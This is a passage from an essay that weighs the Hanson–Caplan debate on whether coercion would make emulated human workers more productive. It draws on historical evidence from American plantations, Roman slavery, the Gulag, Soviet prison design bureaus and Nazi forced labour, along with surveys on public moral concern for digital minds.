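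The most direct evidence that new cotton varieties increased picking rates comes from single plantations. In 1847, 58 people on the Stirling plantation in Louisiana spent four of their 86 picking days on a new variety called Mastodon. Olmstead and Rhode compared each person's picking on those days with the same person's picking on other days, allowing for the time of year, and found that they picked 32 per cent more Mastodon. Four days is a short trial, and that field may have been unusually good, but more effective torture doesn't explain the increase.

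At the Oakland plantation, also in Louisiana, enslaved workers picked an average of 74 pounds of cotton a day in October in the 1810s. In October 1866, after emancipation, 20 freed people there averaged 157 pounds over two days. In *A Time (Not) Apart*, Logan (2015) used his family's records from Mississippi and found that the Logan children of 1952 to 1965 picked more than 95 per cent as much as enslaved children had in the 1850s. The Logans may have had better cotton, so force may have made the enslaved children somewhat faster, but it cannot have made them much faster.

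Baptist offers two more pieces of evidence. British officials took American seed, gins and even planters to India but never managed to compete with American cotton, and picking rates in the South seem to have stopped rising after slavery ended. Both fit his theory but have other possible causes. Seed bred for Mississippi may do badly in India, and the Civil War disrupted Southern farming.

His account of the quotas is harder to defend. Economists call the practice of raising a target whenever somebody beats it a ratchet, and it gives workers a reason to hold back. Olmstead and Rhode (2020), in *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking*, cite a model by Martin Weitzman in which a worker stops at the point where

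C′(y) = b / (1 + λ/r)

Here y is the amount she picks, C′(y) is the burden on her of picking one more pound, and b is the reward or relief from punishment she gets for that pound. The owner adds a share λ of any excess to her next quota, and r is the interest rate at which she discounts the future. If λ is a half and r is 10 per cent, the right-hand side is b/6, so by raising her quota the owner has cut her incentive to a sixth of what it was.

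The few surviving records of quotas do not show owners ratcheting them up. On the Hillyer plantation in Georgia, pickers met their individual targets on only 6 per cent of days. In 1823, James Tait of Alabama set targets 25 per cent higher for Mexican cotton than for an older variety, and in 1824 he lowered his targets because long rains had damaged the crop. Olmstead and Rhode also applied various ratchets to their picking data. The gentlest started afresh each season and usually left the quota unchanged. Pickers would still have missed that quota about three days in four, so owners who whipped them for every miss would have been whipping nearly everybody most of the time.

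The ratchet is also a problem for Caplan's plan to test a few dozen copies and hold all later copies to those results. It gives a test copy a reason to do badly only if she cares what happens to later copies, but Hanson expects copies to identify closely with their clans.

Better seed probably accounts for most of the growth in picking. Pain may still have raised output, because a constant level of terror could have kept it high every year without making it grow. Trevon Logan argues similarly in Murray that people still had to pick the improved cotton at breakneck speed. Caplan's argument requires only that owners got more work with the whip than without it, which is consistent with the picking records.

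### Gangs, tasks and hired time

Owners could use the whip without organising slaves into gangs. Cotton pickers, for example, worked individually, and each had her cotton weighed at the end of the day. Gangs worked in step at jobs such as hoeing, and Fogel estimated that slaves in gangs on larger plantations produced over 70 per cent more than free farmers or slaves on small plantations. Olmstead and Rhode found almost no planter who praised gangs for raising output. They also found that slaves picked faster on large plantations, even though picking was not gang work, so something other than gangs may explain part of large plantations' advantage.

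On the coast of South Carolina and Georgia, planters of rice and Sea Island cotton used the task system. Custom set how much work each person had to do in a day, and anyone who finished early could tend a garden or help a relative. Baptist describes this as a bargain that slaves had won over generations by quiet resistance. Owners also gained, because they could supervise less, supply less food, and spend much of the year away from the malarial swamps.

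An em's owner would find that bargain less attractive. The rice planters lost very little by giving their slaves free time, which the slaves used to grow food. An em at leisure uses hardware that could be running an em at work. Her owner could still offer her the rest of the day off in exchange for good contracts, but he would have to pay for the hardware she used during that time.

In cities and workshops, some slaves had much more freedom. Frederick Douglass, later a famous campaigner against slavery, was a ship's caulker in Baltimore. In his *Narrative* (1845) he describes a deal under which he found his own jobs, paid for his own food, lodging and tools, and gave his owner $3 a week whether or not he had found work. This is almost exactly Hanson's debt arrangement. Douglass had to earn about $6 a week, and half of it went to his owner. His owner cancelled the deal after a few months because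 Douglass was late with a payment. Within weeks Douglass had escaped to the North.

Ironworks come closest to the complex work Hanson describes. The historian Charles Dew found that Southern ironmasters paid skilled slaves for whatever they made beyond a set quota, and rarely whipped them. A resentful forgeman could ruin iron or damage machinery and call it an accident. Sam Williams, who refined iron at Buffalo Forge in Virginia, earned enough from this extra work to open a savings account. But the slaves knew that the ironmasters could still sell them away from their families.

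### Mines, vineyards and households in Rome

The contrast between kinds of work was even greater in the Roman world. Diodorus of Sicily, a historian of the first century BC, wrote that slaves in the silver mines of Spain made their owners enormously rich. Overseers beat them and gave them no rest, and many died. Mining silver by hand is simple work, and anyone can weigh the result, so both Hanson and Caplan would expect the worst treatment there.

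Farm work fits less well with Fenoaltea's theory that careful work, such as tending vines, calls for rewards. Columella, who wrote a farming manual in the first century AD, advised landowners to joke with their slaves and ask their opinion about new jobs, because people work more willingly at something they have helped to plan. But he also wrote that vine-dressers needed quick minds as well as strength. He thought quick minds were most common among unruly men, which was why owners usually had slaves in chains tend their vines. He explained that vine-dressers worked in a supervised group, so their honesty mattered less.

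Skilled slaves in Roman towns worked as doctors, secretaries, teachers and business agents. Many had a *peculium*, a fund that legally belonged to the owner but that the slave managed and could often use to buy freedom. Publius Decimius Eros Merula, a doctor in Assisi, recorded in an inscription that he had paid 50,000 sesterces for his freedom. An ordinary legionary under the emperor Augustus would have needed more than 55 years to earn that much.

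Freedom was a realistic hope for such people, and the freed slave of a Roman citizen could become a citizen too. The economist Peter Temin argued in 2004 that this hope gave Roman slaves a reason to work well and made many of them resemble long-term employees. American slaves had much less hope of freedom. The 1850 census counted 1,467 people freed by their owners that year, out of 3.2 million slaves.

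Selling slaves their freedom also benefited the owner, who could use the money to buy a younger replacement, as Keith Hopkins pointed out in *Conquerors and Slaves* (1978). An em's owner could sell the lawyer her freedom and replace her with a copy he had saved the day before, without having to buy anyone. The copy would still be working towards her own freedom. The price might be low, since the owner would lose so little, but a poor em would have to pay it on top of her rent.

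Romans used terror to control even skilled household slaves. In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the official in charge of the city of Rome. Custom required the execution of every slave under the same roof, about 400 people according to the historian Tacitus. The Senate debated whether to spare them and decided to kill them all. One senator argued that a household could not be safe unless its slaves feared dying for each other's crimes. Slaves who dressed a Roman master and wrote his letters could do him more harm than a miner could, and Romans responded with greater rewards and threats.

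### Skill, bargaining power and escape

The complexity of the work explains much of how owners used punishment and reward, but there are exceptions. Vine-dressers wore chains even though their work took intelligence. Hoeing rice takes about as much judgement as hoeing cotton, but rice workers had free time after finishing their tasks, while cotton workers kept going until dark. Barrow also whipped his house servants, and when three of them robbed his storeroom, he wrote that he had never whipped anyone worse.

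Skilled workers seem to have been protected because owners could not easily check their work. A supervisor could see a badly pruned vine, but an ironmaster could not always tell sabotage from bad luck. An em lawyer would have some of this protection, because checking a contract takes another lawyer, but copying might weaken it. If her owner also gave one contract in ten to a second copy and compared the results, he would spend about 10 a year per lawyer on extra hardware and would often catch a careless copy. He would learn nothing, though, if both copies had decided to put in little effort, which two copies of one person might well do.

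The rice workers had bargaining power of another kind. They belonged to old communities that resisted any increase in the daily task, and their owners were often away. Ems in a copy clan would find it even easier to agree, and if they all refused to work at once, their owner would have nobody to replace them. But he could restore a copy saved before the refusal and not tell her about it, while a planter could not erase his workers' memory of a dispute they had won.

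Human slaves also cost money to replace. In the 1850s a strong field hand could sell for more than $1,000, so an owner who crippled one lost something valuable. The men who ran twentieth-century labour camps did not bear that loss in the same way. Alan Olmstead asks in Murray how people weakened by daily whippings could have recovered in time to pick more cotton than before. An em's owner would not face either problem, because he could hurt a copy until she was useless and then start again from the file.

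The chance that slaves would escape could give an owner a reason to offer better terms, and Hanson lists it among the reasons for mixed control, but it could also make the owner more violent. When one of Barrow's men kept running away, Barrow went after him with slave hunters, who made their dogs pull the man out of a tree. An owner's response may have depended on whether he thought he could catch runaways. Hanson can think of only two modern trends that favour slavery, easier monitoring and easier prevention of escape, and he expects both to continue among ems.

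Even if an em could escape, threatening to do so would give it less leverage over its owner. When Douglass reached the North, his owner lost a skilled caulker and all his future earnings. If the lawyer managed to send a copy of herself to a friendly landlord, the copy would be free, but the original would still be working for her owner, who would have lost nothing.

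## Skilled and unskilled work under threat in Soviet and Nazi forced labour

In his review for Econlib, Caplan cited the forced labour of Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, which used pain freely because the penalty for quitting was death. Hanson answered that neither country's slaves were known for high productivity. Caplan agreed, but said this was because the camps existed mainly to crush hated enemies. For complex work, his example was Stalin's nuclear scientists.

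### Food for output in the Gulag

The Gulag was the Soviet agency that ran the labour camps, and its name now also means the camps. The camps held 2.5 million prisoners at their peak in the early 1950s. According to Gregory's *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*, that was only about 2 per cent of Soviet workers, but prisoners made up about a fifth of construction workers. Soviet leaders hoped that close supervision would make prisoners as productive as free workers, at little more than the cost of keeping them alive.

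Camp officials could punish a prisoner for poor work by isolating him for 20 days or stopping his letters for six months, but they relied mostly on food. Every job had a norm, an amount of work to finish in a set time. Prisoners who exceeded it ate better, and those who missed it usually ate less. Borodkin and Ertz explain in *Compensation Versus Coercion in the Soviet GULAG* that this often defeated its purpose, because the prisoners were already close to starvation. If a man on full rations could do 95 per cent of his norm, and the camp cut his food until he was a tenth weaker, he would do about 86 per cent and get even less to eat. Many prisoners on reduced rations fell ill with dysentery or tuberculosis, and many died.

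Camps often set rations for a whole brigade, so one weak man could cost his workmates food, much as in Hanson's galley.

Hunger weakened prisoners because their bodies lacked fuel. An em's owner would not face this problem, because an em could feel starved while her hardware ran at full power. The feeling would not kill her, though it might distract her from her contracts.

Some camps took more care of their prisoners. The main example in Borodkin and Ertz's *Coercion versus Motivation* is Norilsk, an Arctic complex that produced nickel for Soviet industry and the army. In 1942 and 1943, about a quarter of all camp prisoners died each year, compared with 5.5 per cent at Norilsk. Doctors had picked fairly healthy people to go there, and former prisoners said that conditions were somewhat better than elsewhere. But the managers still worked prisoners extremely hard. In 1942 the average prisoner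 in production or construction worked 349 days. Wind and frost were too severe for outdoor work on at least 33 days a year, but in 1947 the average prisoner missed only two days of work because of them, although that average includes people who worked indoors.

### Shorter sentences and wages

From the early 1930s, the Soviet camps also offered prisoners earlier release for good work. *Trading Effort for Freedom* (Ertz 2003) gives the scale that many camps used from 1948. A prisoner who just met his norm earned half a day off his sentence for each day worked. At 121 per cent of the norm he earned a whole day, and at 151 per cent he earned two.

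This cost the camps a lot of labour. If a prisoner earns c days of credit for each day worked, he serves only a fraction of his sentence:

q = 1 / (1 + c)

With one day of credit, q is a half, so a camp that takes in prisoners at a steady rate ends up with half as many as before. Each now does 121 per cent of the norm. If each did 100 per cent before, the camp's output falls to 0.5 × 1.21, or about 61 per cent of its earlier level.

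Officials could still gain, because a camp with half as many prisoners costs about half as much to run. Suppose each prisoner costs 100 to keep and produces 102 without credits. A camp of 1,000 then has a surplus of 2,000. With credits, the camp has 500 prisoners who produce about 123 each, and the surplus is about 11,700. Ertz concludes that Gulag officials cared more about covering their costs than about total output. If they had favoured credits to raise output, they would have had to discount the future by about 53 per cent a year, assuming ten-year sentences.

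In 1939 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, abolished the credits because the camps expected to be more than 130,000 prisoners short. He instead offered good workers better food and housing, and punished shirkers more harshly. Khlevnyuk reports in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953* that some of those accused of disrupting production were executed. After the war, officials complained that the remaining incentives were "utterly insufficient", and the government gradually brought credits back. At some sites, the share of prisoners who beat their norms by more than a quarter reportedly doubled, to over half.

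The credits also brought out skills that prisoners had hidden. A Gulag manager reported that people who had always looked for easy jobs, as servants or in the stores, were now asking to do the camp's main work and complaining that it wasted their qualifications. Managers could not have threatened prisoners into using skills that nobody knew they had. A copied lawyer could likewise hide anything she had learned since she was copied.

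Norilsk lost many of its most skilled prisoners to early release, and 80 per cent of the new arrivals had no qualifications. An em's owner would avoid this loss by keeping saved copies.

In 1950 the Soviet government introduced wages in most camps. At Norilsk the average prisoner received about 225 roubles a month after deductions for food and clothing, about 15 per cent of what free workers in similar jobs earned. Output per worker in the Gulag rose by 14 per cent between the first and second quarters of 1951. But the first quarter is winter, and the officials who reported the gain had lobbied for wages. At the Vorkuta coal mines, daily output per worker rose by 7 per cent between the first and second halves of 1950. Prisoners there also spent five times as much on food in the camp shops, so they may have worked better partly because they ate better.

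### What prisoners produced and why officials released them

Even with wages, prisoners did worse than free workers. In 1951, 27.4 per cent of prisoners missed their norms, compared with 10.9 per cent of free workers at the same ministry's enterprises. At one hydroelectric project the figures were 69 and 8 per cent. Free workers were also about twice as likely to reach at least double their norm.

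These figures do not measure how much each person produced, and many prisoners were ill or new to their jobs. The true gap may have been larger, because both prisoners and their bosses gained by exaggerating how much work the prisoners had done. Prisoners called this exaggeration *tufta*, and it saved many lives. Many of the free workers also had limited freedom. At Norilsk in 1950, about 80 per cent of them were former prisoners or exiles.

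Some of what prisoners built was of little use. More than 100,000 of them dug the White Sea–Baltic Canal in two years, but by 1950 ships were using only a fifth of its capacity. Khlevnyuk argues that cheap labour encouraged leaders to start huge projects without checking whether anyone needed them.

Officials turned more to free workers as the work became more technical. Machines did 52 per cent of earth-moving in 1946 and 88 per cent in 1952. In 1951 the interior minister asked to release 6,000 prisoners early to work as free employees on two hydroelectric stations, because the projects lacked skilled machine operators. This supports Hanson's view that coercion becomes less useful as work becomes more complex.

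Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and by the end of the month his successors had announced an amnesty. According to von Geldern's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG*, it covered people with sentences of up to five years, mothers of young children and several other groups. About 1.5 million people left the camps and prisons within three months. Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag* argues that this was possible only because officials already had a plan. In 1951 a deputy minister, Mamulov, had proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners into exile to work for wages, which he estimated would save 8 billion roubles a year. Officials had long complained that the camps cost more than they produced and turned petty offenders into professional criminals. Khlevnyuk adds that there were revolts in the camps, and that the ministry had started construction projects that would cost 105 billion roubles but had only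 13 billion to spend on them in 1953.

The Gulag's losses do not show that captive ems would be unprofitable. Guards accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of the cost of keeping a prisoner, and many prisoners were too ill to work. An em's owner would not have to pay for guards or for the upkeep of sick workers.

### Aircraft designed in prison

The Soviet police also ran prison design bureaus, or *sharashkas*, where captive engineers and scientists worked on aircraft, weapons and other equipment. In 1929 they arrested the aircraft designer Nikolai Polikarpov, whose wooden fighter, the I-6, was behind schedule. He and other imprisoned designers produced another fighter, the I-5, which flew in April 1930. The air force chose it over the I-6, and factories built about 800.

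This may be Caplan's best example, because Polikarpov worked on one aircraft while free and on the other as a prisoner. But the prison brought together designers from rival bureaus, and free engineers had already begun planning the I-5. He might have done just as well with the same colleagues outside prison.

Police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designer, in 1937, and he led the design of the Tu-2 bomber in a Moscow prison design bureau (sharashka). Another prisoner there, Vladimir Petlyakov, designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2 dive bomber, and factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s. Leonid Kerber, an engineer who worked with them as a prisoner, remembered clean beds, good food and a library. The police released Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941, each after his aircraft had flown.

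The designers therefore had a chance of freedom if they succeeded and faced the threat of an ordinary camp if they failed. They knew how bad the camps were. Sergei Korolev, who later led the team that launched the first satellite, had nearly died at a gold mine in the Far East before the police moved him to Tupolev's bureau. Nobody can tell how much of the designers' effort came from fear and how much from hope.

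Many captive engineers never got such a chance. In 1940 only 623 of the 1,200 specialists imprisoned at Norilsk were working in their own fields. One engineer there, Gayevsky, proposed an improvement in 1942 that saved 185,100 roubles. He received 100 roubles and the right to eat engineers' meals. Judging by his memoir, the meals mattered more to him than the money.

Alexander Solzhenitsyn based his novel *In the First Circle* on the sharashka where he worked, which developed secure telephones. In the novel, one character designs a device for encoding speech, burns the drawing and uses what he remembers to bargain for his freedom. An em could try the same thing, because her owner could copy her brain without being able to read the idea in it.

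### The scientists who built Stalin's bomb

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the Soviet atomic project. Stalin put Beria in charge in August 1945, the physicist Igor Kurchatov led the scientific work, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Prisoners did much of the building. Khlevnyuk reports that special military projects, most of them atomic, made up between 21 and 31 per cent of the interior ministry's construction from 1947 to 1949. The leading Soviet scientists, however, were employees, and many lived with their families in closed towns.

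The evidence for threats against these scientists varies a good deal:

| What happened, or is said to have happened | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The police shot several physicists from a leading institute in Kharkov in 1937 | Police records |
| The police held the physicist Lev Landau for a year from April 1938 | Police records and letters asking for his release |
| Pyotr Kapitsa lost his institute in 1946 after he criticised Beria and left the project | His letters to Stalin and official orders |
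| Stalin told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, since "we can always shoot them later" | A remark that reached historians at second hand |
| Beria gave the highest honours to the people he would have shot if the test had failed | A story that Holloway thinks may be untrue |

The Soviet bomb scientists had good reason to be afraid, even if the two most famous stories are false. But failure did not automatically mean death. In June 1946 the government ordered them to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948. They missed that date by 20 months, and Stalin extended the deadline and had none of their leaders shot.

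Scientists could also sometimes refuse. Kapitsa did, and spent years doing experiments at his country house, but he was famous abroad and a lesser scientist might not have dared to do the same. Andrei Sakharov turned down two invitations to join nuclear work before officials assigned him to it in 1948 without asking him.

Landau is the clearest example of a scientist working out of fear. He did difficult calculations for the bombs and won state prizes for them, but he tried to keep his part in the project small. The secret police later recorded him calling himself a learned slave. A colleague remembered him saying, after Stalin's death, that he was no longer afraid and would stop this work. So fear can make an unwilling scientist do excellent theoretical physics. But Landau did what he was asked and tried to avoid being asked for more, which would be a serious drawback in a job that depends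 on initiative.

Others had better reasons to work hard. Many Soviet scientists had lived through the German invasion and believed that their country needed its own bomb. Stalin also told Kurchatov in January 1946 that the state could let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars, and he soon raised scientists' pay. Nikolaus Riehl, a German whom the Soviets took to Russia in 1945 to produce uranium metal, later called his memoir *Ten Years in a Golden Cage*. He could not go home for ten years, but he received a house, a large sum of money and the title Hero of Socialist Labour.

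Spies saved the Soviet bomb project time. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without this help. He also thinks the supply of uranium affected the date more than anything else did. Threatening physicists could not speed up that supply, but Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov estimated had saved about a year.

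Fear may have led Soviet scientists to build Stalin a worse bomb. Kurchatov's team had a better design of their own but copied the American one because they knew it worked and could not risk a failure. Their own design, tested in 1951, was about half the weight of the copy and nearly twice as powerful. A frightened lawyer might similarly reuse an old contract that had never caused trouble, even if she could write a better one.

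### Forced workers in German industry

In the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion. German officials tried to measure how much they produced. The historian Ulrich Herbert cites wartime estimates from the Rhineland and Westphalia:

| Group | Output compared with German workers |
|---|---|
| Soviet civilians, men | 80–100% |
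| Soviet civilians, women | 90–100% of German women's output |
| Belgians | 80–100% |
| Dutch | 60–80% |
| Poles | 60–80% |
| Prisoners of war in metalworking | About 70% |
| Prisoners of war in mining | About 50% |

These estimates are rough, and the groups did different jobs, but the figure for Soviet men suggests that harsh treatment doesn't always ruin output. German employers and police treated Soviet men much worse than Dutch workers, yet the Soviet men seem to have produced more. Fear may be one reason, since a Dutch worker who slacked had less to lose. Concentration camp prisoners, who had the worst conditions, often produced half as much as a German worker or less.

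Soviet workers were much less productive when they first arrived in large numbers in 1942. Employers complained that many were too hungry to work, and the government raised their rations. Günther Falkenhahn, who ran coal mines in Upper Silesia, then introduced "performance feeding", which took food from workers who fell below the norm and gave it to those who exceeded it. In 1944 the government extended this system, which had the same flaw as the Gulag's rations, to other foreign workers.

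The SS, which ran the concentration camps, also tried rewards. In May 1943 its economic office issued rules that let commandants give productive prisoners extra letters, tobacco and coupons for the camp canteen. Another reward was a visit to a camp brothel, where the SS forced women prisoners to work. The scheme suggests that even the SS did not think terror was enough to make prisoners productive. But the canteens often had little to sell, and there is not much evidence that the rewards raised output.

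Sabotage was a bigger problem in complex work. At an underground factory near Nordhausen, concentration camp prisoners helped assemble nearly 6,000 V-2 rockets. The prisoners came from the Mittelbau-Dora camps, and about a third of the roughly 60,000 people sent to those camps died. Guards hanged about 200 prisoners for alleged sabotage. Many rockets failed, but engineers could seldom tell whether a prisoner had spoiled one on purpose, because the design was new, the parts were often poor, and exhausted or untrained workers could make the same faults, such as badly soldered joints, as saboteurs.

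### The forgers of Sachsenhausen

Some concentration camp prisoners did excellent work under threat of death. From 1942 the SS officer Bernhard Krüger assembled about 140 Jewish prisoners, including printers, engravers and bank clerks, at the Sachsenhausen camp to forge British banknotes. They made almost nine million notes with a face value of about £134 million, and bank staff had great difficulty detecting the best of them.

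Krüger used privileges as well as fear to make the forgers work. He let them grow their hair and gave them better food, cigarettes, newspapers and a table-tennis table. But the SS killed several who became seriously ill, because a hospital patient might have revealed the forgery. The others expected to be killed when the job was finished.

That expectation gave them a reason to work slowly. When Krüger ordered them to forge American dollars as well, some prisoners deliberately delayed the work for months, according to survivors. Lawrence Malkin's history *Krueger's Men* (2006) suggests that Krüger did not mind, because he might have to go to the front if the operation ended. The prisoners produced good samples early in 1945, after his superiors set a deadline, but by then it was too late to print many notes.

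Their experience shows that a threat of death makes people work if they will be killed for failing, but gives them strong reason to prolong the work if they will be killed once it is finished. An em who feared deletion would have the same reason to prolong a job if her owner planned to delete her at the end of it. Her owner could avoid this by deleting her at a fixed time, whether or not she had finished.

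### Whether the camps wanted output

We could learn little from these cases about profit-seeking owners if Caplan were right that the camps' main aim was to crush enemies. Strong evidence supports his view. Between August 1937 and November 1938, Soviet authorities executed almost 700,000 people. Khlevnyuk notes that many were healthy men with skills that the camps badly needed, and concludes that killing supposed enemies mattered more to the state than using their labour. In November 1943, the SS similarly shot about 42,000 Jews in the Lublin district, many of them workers in camps that supplied the German war effort.

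But the aims of the Soviet camps varied by period and by level. Stalin decided on the mass arrests largely for political reasons, and Gulag officials then had to meet production plans with whoever arrived. Ertz (2007), in *Forced Labour in Noril'sk*, argues that these officials treated prisoners primarily as an economic resource, at Norilsk and in the camp system as a whole. By the late 1940s they had wide powers to punish workers who could not quit, and they were under strong pressure to raise output. They repeatedly asked their superiors for permission to pay wages. This is a serious problem for Caplan because most of the work was digging, mining and felling trees, and even Hanson accepts that threats can be useful in such jobs.

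Caplan could reply more convincingly that camp directors, unlike slave owners, lost none of their own money when a worker died. *Life in the Gulag* notes that American states commonly compensated owners for slaves the state executed. Most Soviet camp directors stayed in a post only two or three years, so a director could work prisoners to exhaustion and leave his successor with the consequences. Directors also had to use whoever the courts sent, whereas an em's owner could choose one excellent lawyer and make a thousand copies of her. The Gulag was therefore a poor test of what a careful owner could achieve through fear.

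### The same people working free

Skilled people can do excellent work under threat, as Tupolev, Landau and the forgers did, so fear does not make complex work impossible. Caplan makes the stronger claim that captive workers would be more productive if their owners used torture. Testing that would require comparing the same people doing the same task with the same equipment, both under threat and free. No historical case provides this comparison.

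The closest comparison for the bomb is the American project, whose scientists could quit. They began large-scale work in 1942 and successfully tested a bomb in July 1945, taking about a year less than the Soviet team even though they had no finished design to copy. But America had far more money and industry, and no invading army had wrecked its cities, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of how fear affected the work.

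Comparing the same person before and after release does not solve the problem either. Tupolev designed successful jet bombers and airliners as a free man, but by then he had better engines and a much larger organisation. Korolev achieved far more as a free rocket designer than he had at the gold mine, but this shows only that sending him there was a mistake. People also remember sharashkas for the aircraft that went into production and have mostly forgotten the projects that failed.

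An employer of ems could run an experiment missing from the historical record by making two copies of the lawyer, paying one, threatening the other, and giving both the same contracts. A one-day test might miss the slower effects of fear, such as hiding skills, sabotage and exhaustion, so he would need to run both copies for months of their own time. At a thousand times human speed, six months would take a little over four hours.

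## Whether people and laws would protect emulated workers

A law could forbid owners to inflict pain on captive ems, even where pain would make the ems more profitable. Caplan expects no such law, because he thinks most people would feel very little sympathy for ems. Hanson replies that the first ems would be volunteers from societies that already forbid slavery.

### How much depends on sympathy

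In a July 2016 Econlib post assessing Hanson's attempt to state his view, Caplan agreed that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers do. He also said that the United States would not enslave Canadians even if it were profitable, and that few Americans would consider it. On this view, people refrain from enslaving each other today largely out of sympathy, so ems would be in danger as soon as people stopped seeing them as human.

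Caplan thinks people would never protect emulated workers (ems). He argues that empathy evolved mainly to encourage cooperation between humans, and that people feel only a little for other animals. Hanson took him to mean that people would treat ems like other mammals, but Caplan clarified that they would treat ems worse than that, more like videogame characters. As evidence, he cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people change their attitude as soon as they learn that a human-looking character is a machine. A reader replied that fiction is very weak evidence, and that ems could beg for their lives and write to their government representatives.

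Caplan's own view is better evidence than the television series. He doubts that ems would be conscious, so he thinks they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, and he calls his scenario a great outcome. Even a kind person who believed that ems feel no pain would see no reason to protect them.

Hanson's volunteers would have friends, money and time to sign contracts before anyone scanned them. But a contract protects an em only if courts treat her as a party to it. Since the scan destroys the volunteer's brain, a court might decide that the volunteer has died and that the file belongs to the firm that made it. Hanson also concedes on Overcoming Bias that he can't offer much assurance about attitudes to slavery, because so much would change in the em era. Human legislatures would be slow to correct a mistake, since ems running at a thousand times human speed would experience 500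 years while a bill took six months to pass.

### What people say about copied brains

Carter Allen and Caviola, psychologists who study attitudes to digital minds, published a survey of 400 Americans in 2024. They told participants that digital humans had exact simulations of human brains and bodies and could suffer just as much as biological humans. On a scale where 100 meant as bad as harming a typical human, participants on average rated harming a digital human at 44 and harming a chimpanzee at 84. Many evidently did not accept the description, because participants rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at only 54.

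Caplan was therefore right that people would rank ems below at least one mammal, though a score of 44 seems higher than people would give a videogame character. Doubt that digital humans can suffer explains much of the low score. When participants rated a being's capacity to suffer 10 points higher, they rated harming it about 6.5 points worse, while rating its intelligence 10 points higher added only about 1 point. If the link with suffering is causal, convincing everybody that digital humans suffer as much as humans would raise their score from 44 to about 75, still below the chimpanzee's.

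The same participants then discussed either chimpanzees or digital humans with a chatbot for four rounds. The chatbot argued that harming such beings was as bad as harming a human, and the score for digital humans rose from 44 to 57. Some people may have changed their answers to please the researchers. Still, if her owner let her talk to voters, an em could presumably argue for herself at least as well as a chatbot did in 2024.

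Ali Ladak and Caviola tested what would persuade people that a machine has feelings. For *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, they asked more than 1,000 Americans to imagine meeting a warm, slightly shy colleague called Emma in the year 2100, then learning she was an AI. Six groups each read a different version of the story. Caviola described the results in PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds*. On a scale from 0 to 100 for having real feelings, ChatGPT scored about 10, an ant about 45 and a human almost 100. In the table, the second through fifth versions each add something to the one before.

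| What participants read about Emma | Average rating of her feelings |
|---|---|
| She seems human in a one-hour video call | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| The participant has talked to her daily for a year and grown close to her | Still below the ant |
| She is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Slightly below the ant |
| She has a robot body that nobody can tell from a human one | Level with the ant |
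| She is a childhood friend whose surgeons replaced her brain with chips, one neuron at a time | Above the ant, but nearer to it than to a chimpanzee |

Other people would have known Hanson's first ems when they were human, as with the childhood friend. That may help the original lawyer among her old colleagues, but it would help her ten-thousandth copy less, because no human has met that copy.

These averages combine high ratings of Emma from many participants with very low ones from many others, so Caviola thinks society is more likely to be divided than indifferent. He also warns that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Someone who talks to an em every day may come to care about her more than one would predict from these ratings.

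The Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked about AI more broadly in its AIMS survey of 3,500 people, with one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2021, 82 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve protection from people who would deliberately cause them pain. Respondents showed more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for some other kinds of AI. In 2023, 71 per cent thought sentient AIs deserved respect, but only 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that concern for the welfare of AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, and that the institute ran another wave in 2025.

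These answers look much kinder than the ones about Emma, mainly because the questions were about sentient AIs. Caplan predicts that people would not believe ems were sentient, and a respondent could want to protect sentient machines while denying that any exist. In the first wave, 58 per cent of respondents also favoured banning the development of sentient AI, which would protect ems only by preventing them from existing.

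### What experts expect the public to support

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 researchers and forecasters to imagine the world ten years after the first digital mind is created, meaning a computer system that can have experiences. The median expert thought that 60 per cent of citizens would believe such minds existed, 50 per cent would want them to have basic protection from harm, and 30 per cent would support civil rights for them, such as self-ownership. Only one expert in ten expected a majority to support civil rights. The experts also thought the public would badly underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or benefit.

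The experts' answers varied widely, and the sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously. The experts were also told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, not an emulation. They thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of experience, but the story of Emma suggests that the public would give little weight to this difference.

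Both the experts' forecasts and the AIMS answers show more support for preventing pain than for granting rights. A law that reflected those opinions would forbid the punishments Caplan describes, but it would not let the lawyer own her machine, vote or refuse to be copied.

### From concern to behaviour

A small experiment tested whether people would give up money to avoid harming an AI. For *Moral Concern for AI*, Allen, Caviola and Joshua Lewis had 498 Americans play three rounds of a game with a chatbot that claimed to be conscious. In each round, participants could earn an extra five cents by pressing a button that harmed the chatbot. If they did, it begged them to stop. Most participants thought it could feel little or nothing. Even so, participants pressed the button in an average of 1.4 of the three rounds, giving up the money more than half the time.

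This is more restraint than Caplan would predict, but the temptation was only 15 cents in total and the victim was pleading on the screen. A client who buys a finished contract would not see the em who drafted it. Caplan similarly argues that owners of human slaves treated those in the household better because people sympathise more with those they see every day. Competition also favours the owners with the fewest scruples. If half of them refused to hurt ems and the other half could sell contracts more cheaply by hurting them, those who refused would lose customers.

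People may be more willing to take advantage of a machine than to torment it. In nine experiments reported in *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had people play cooperation games with either a human or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but were less willing to cooperate with it in return. Caplan expects owners to choose docile ems, which would be easy to exploit in this way.

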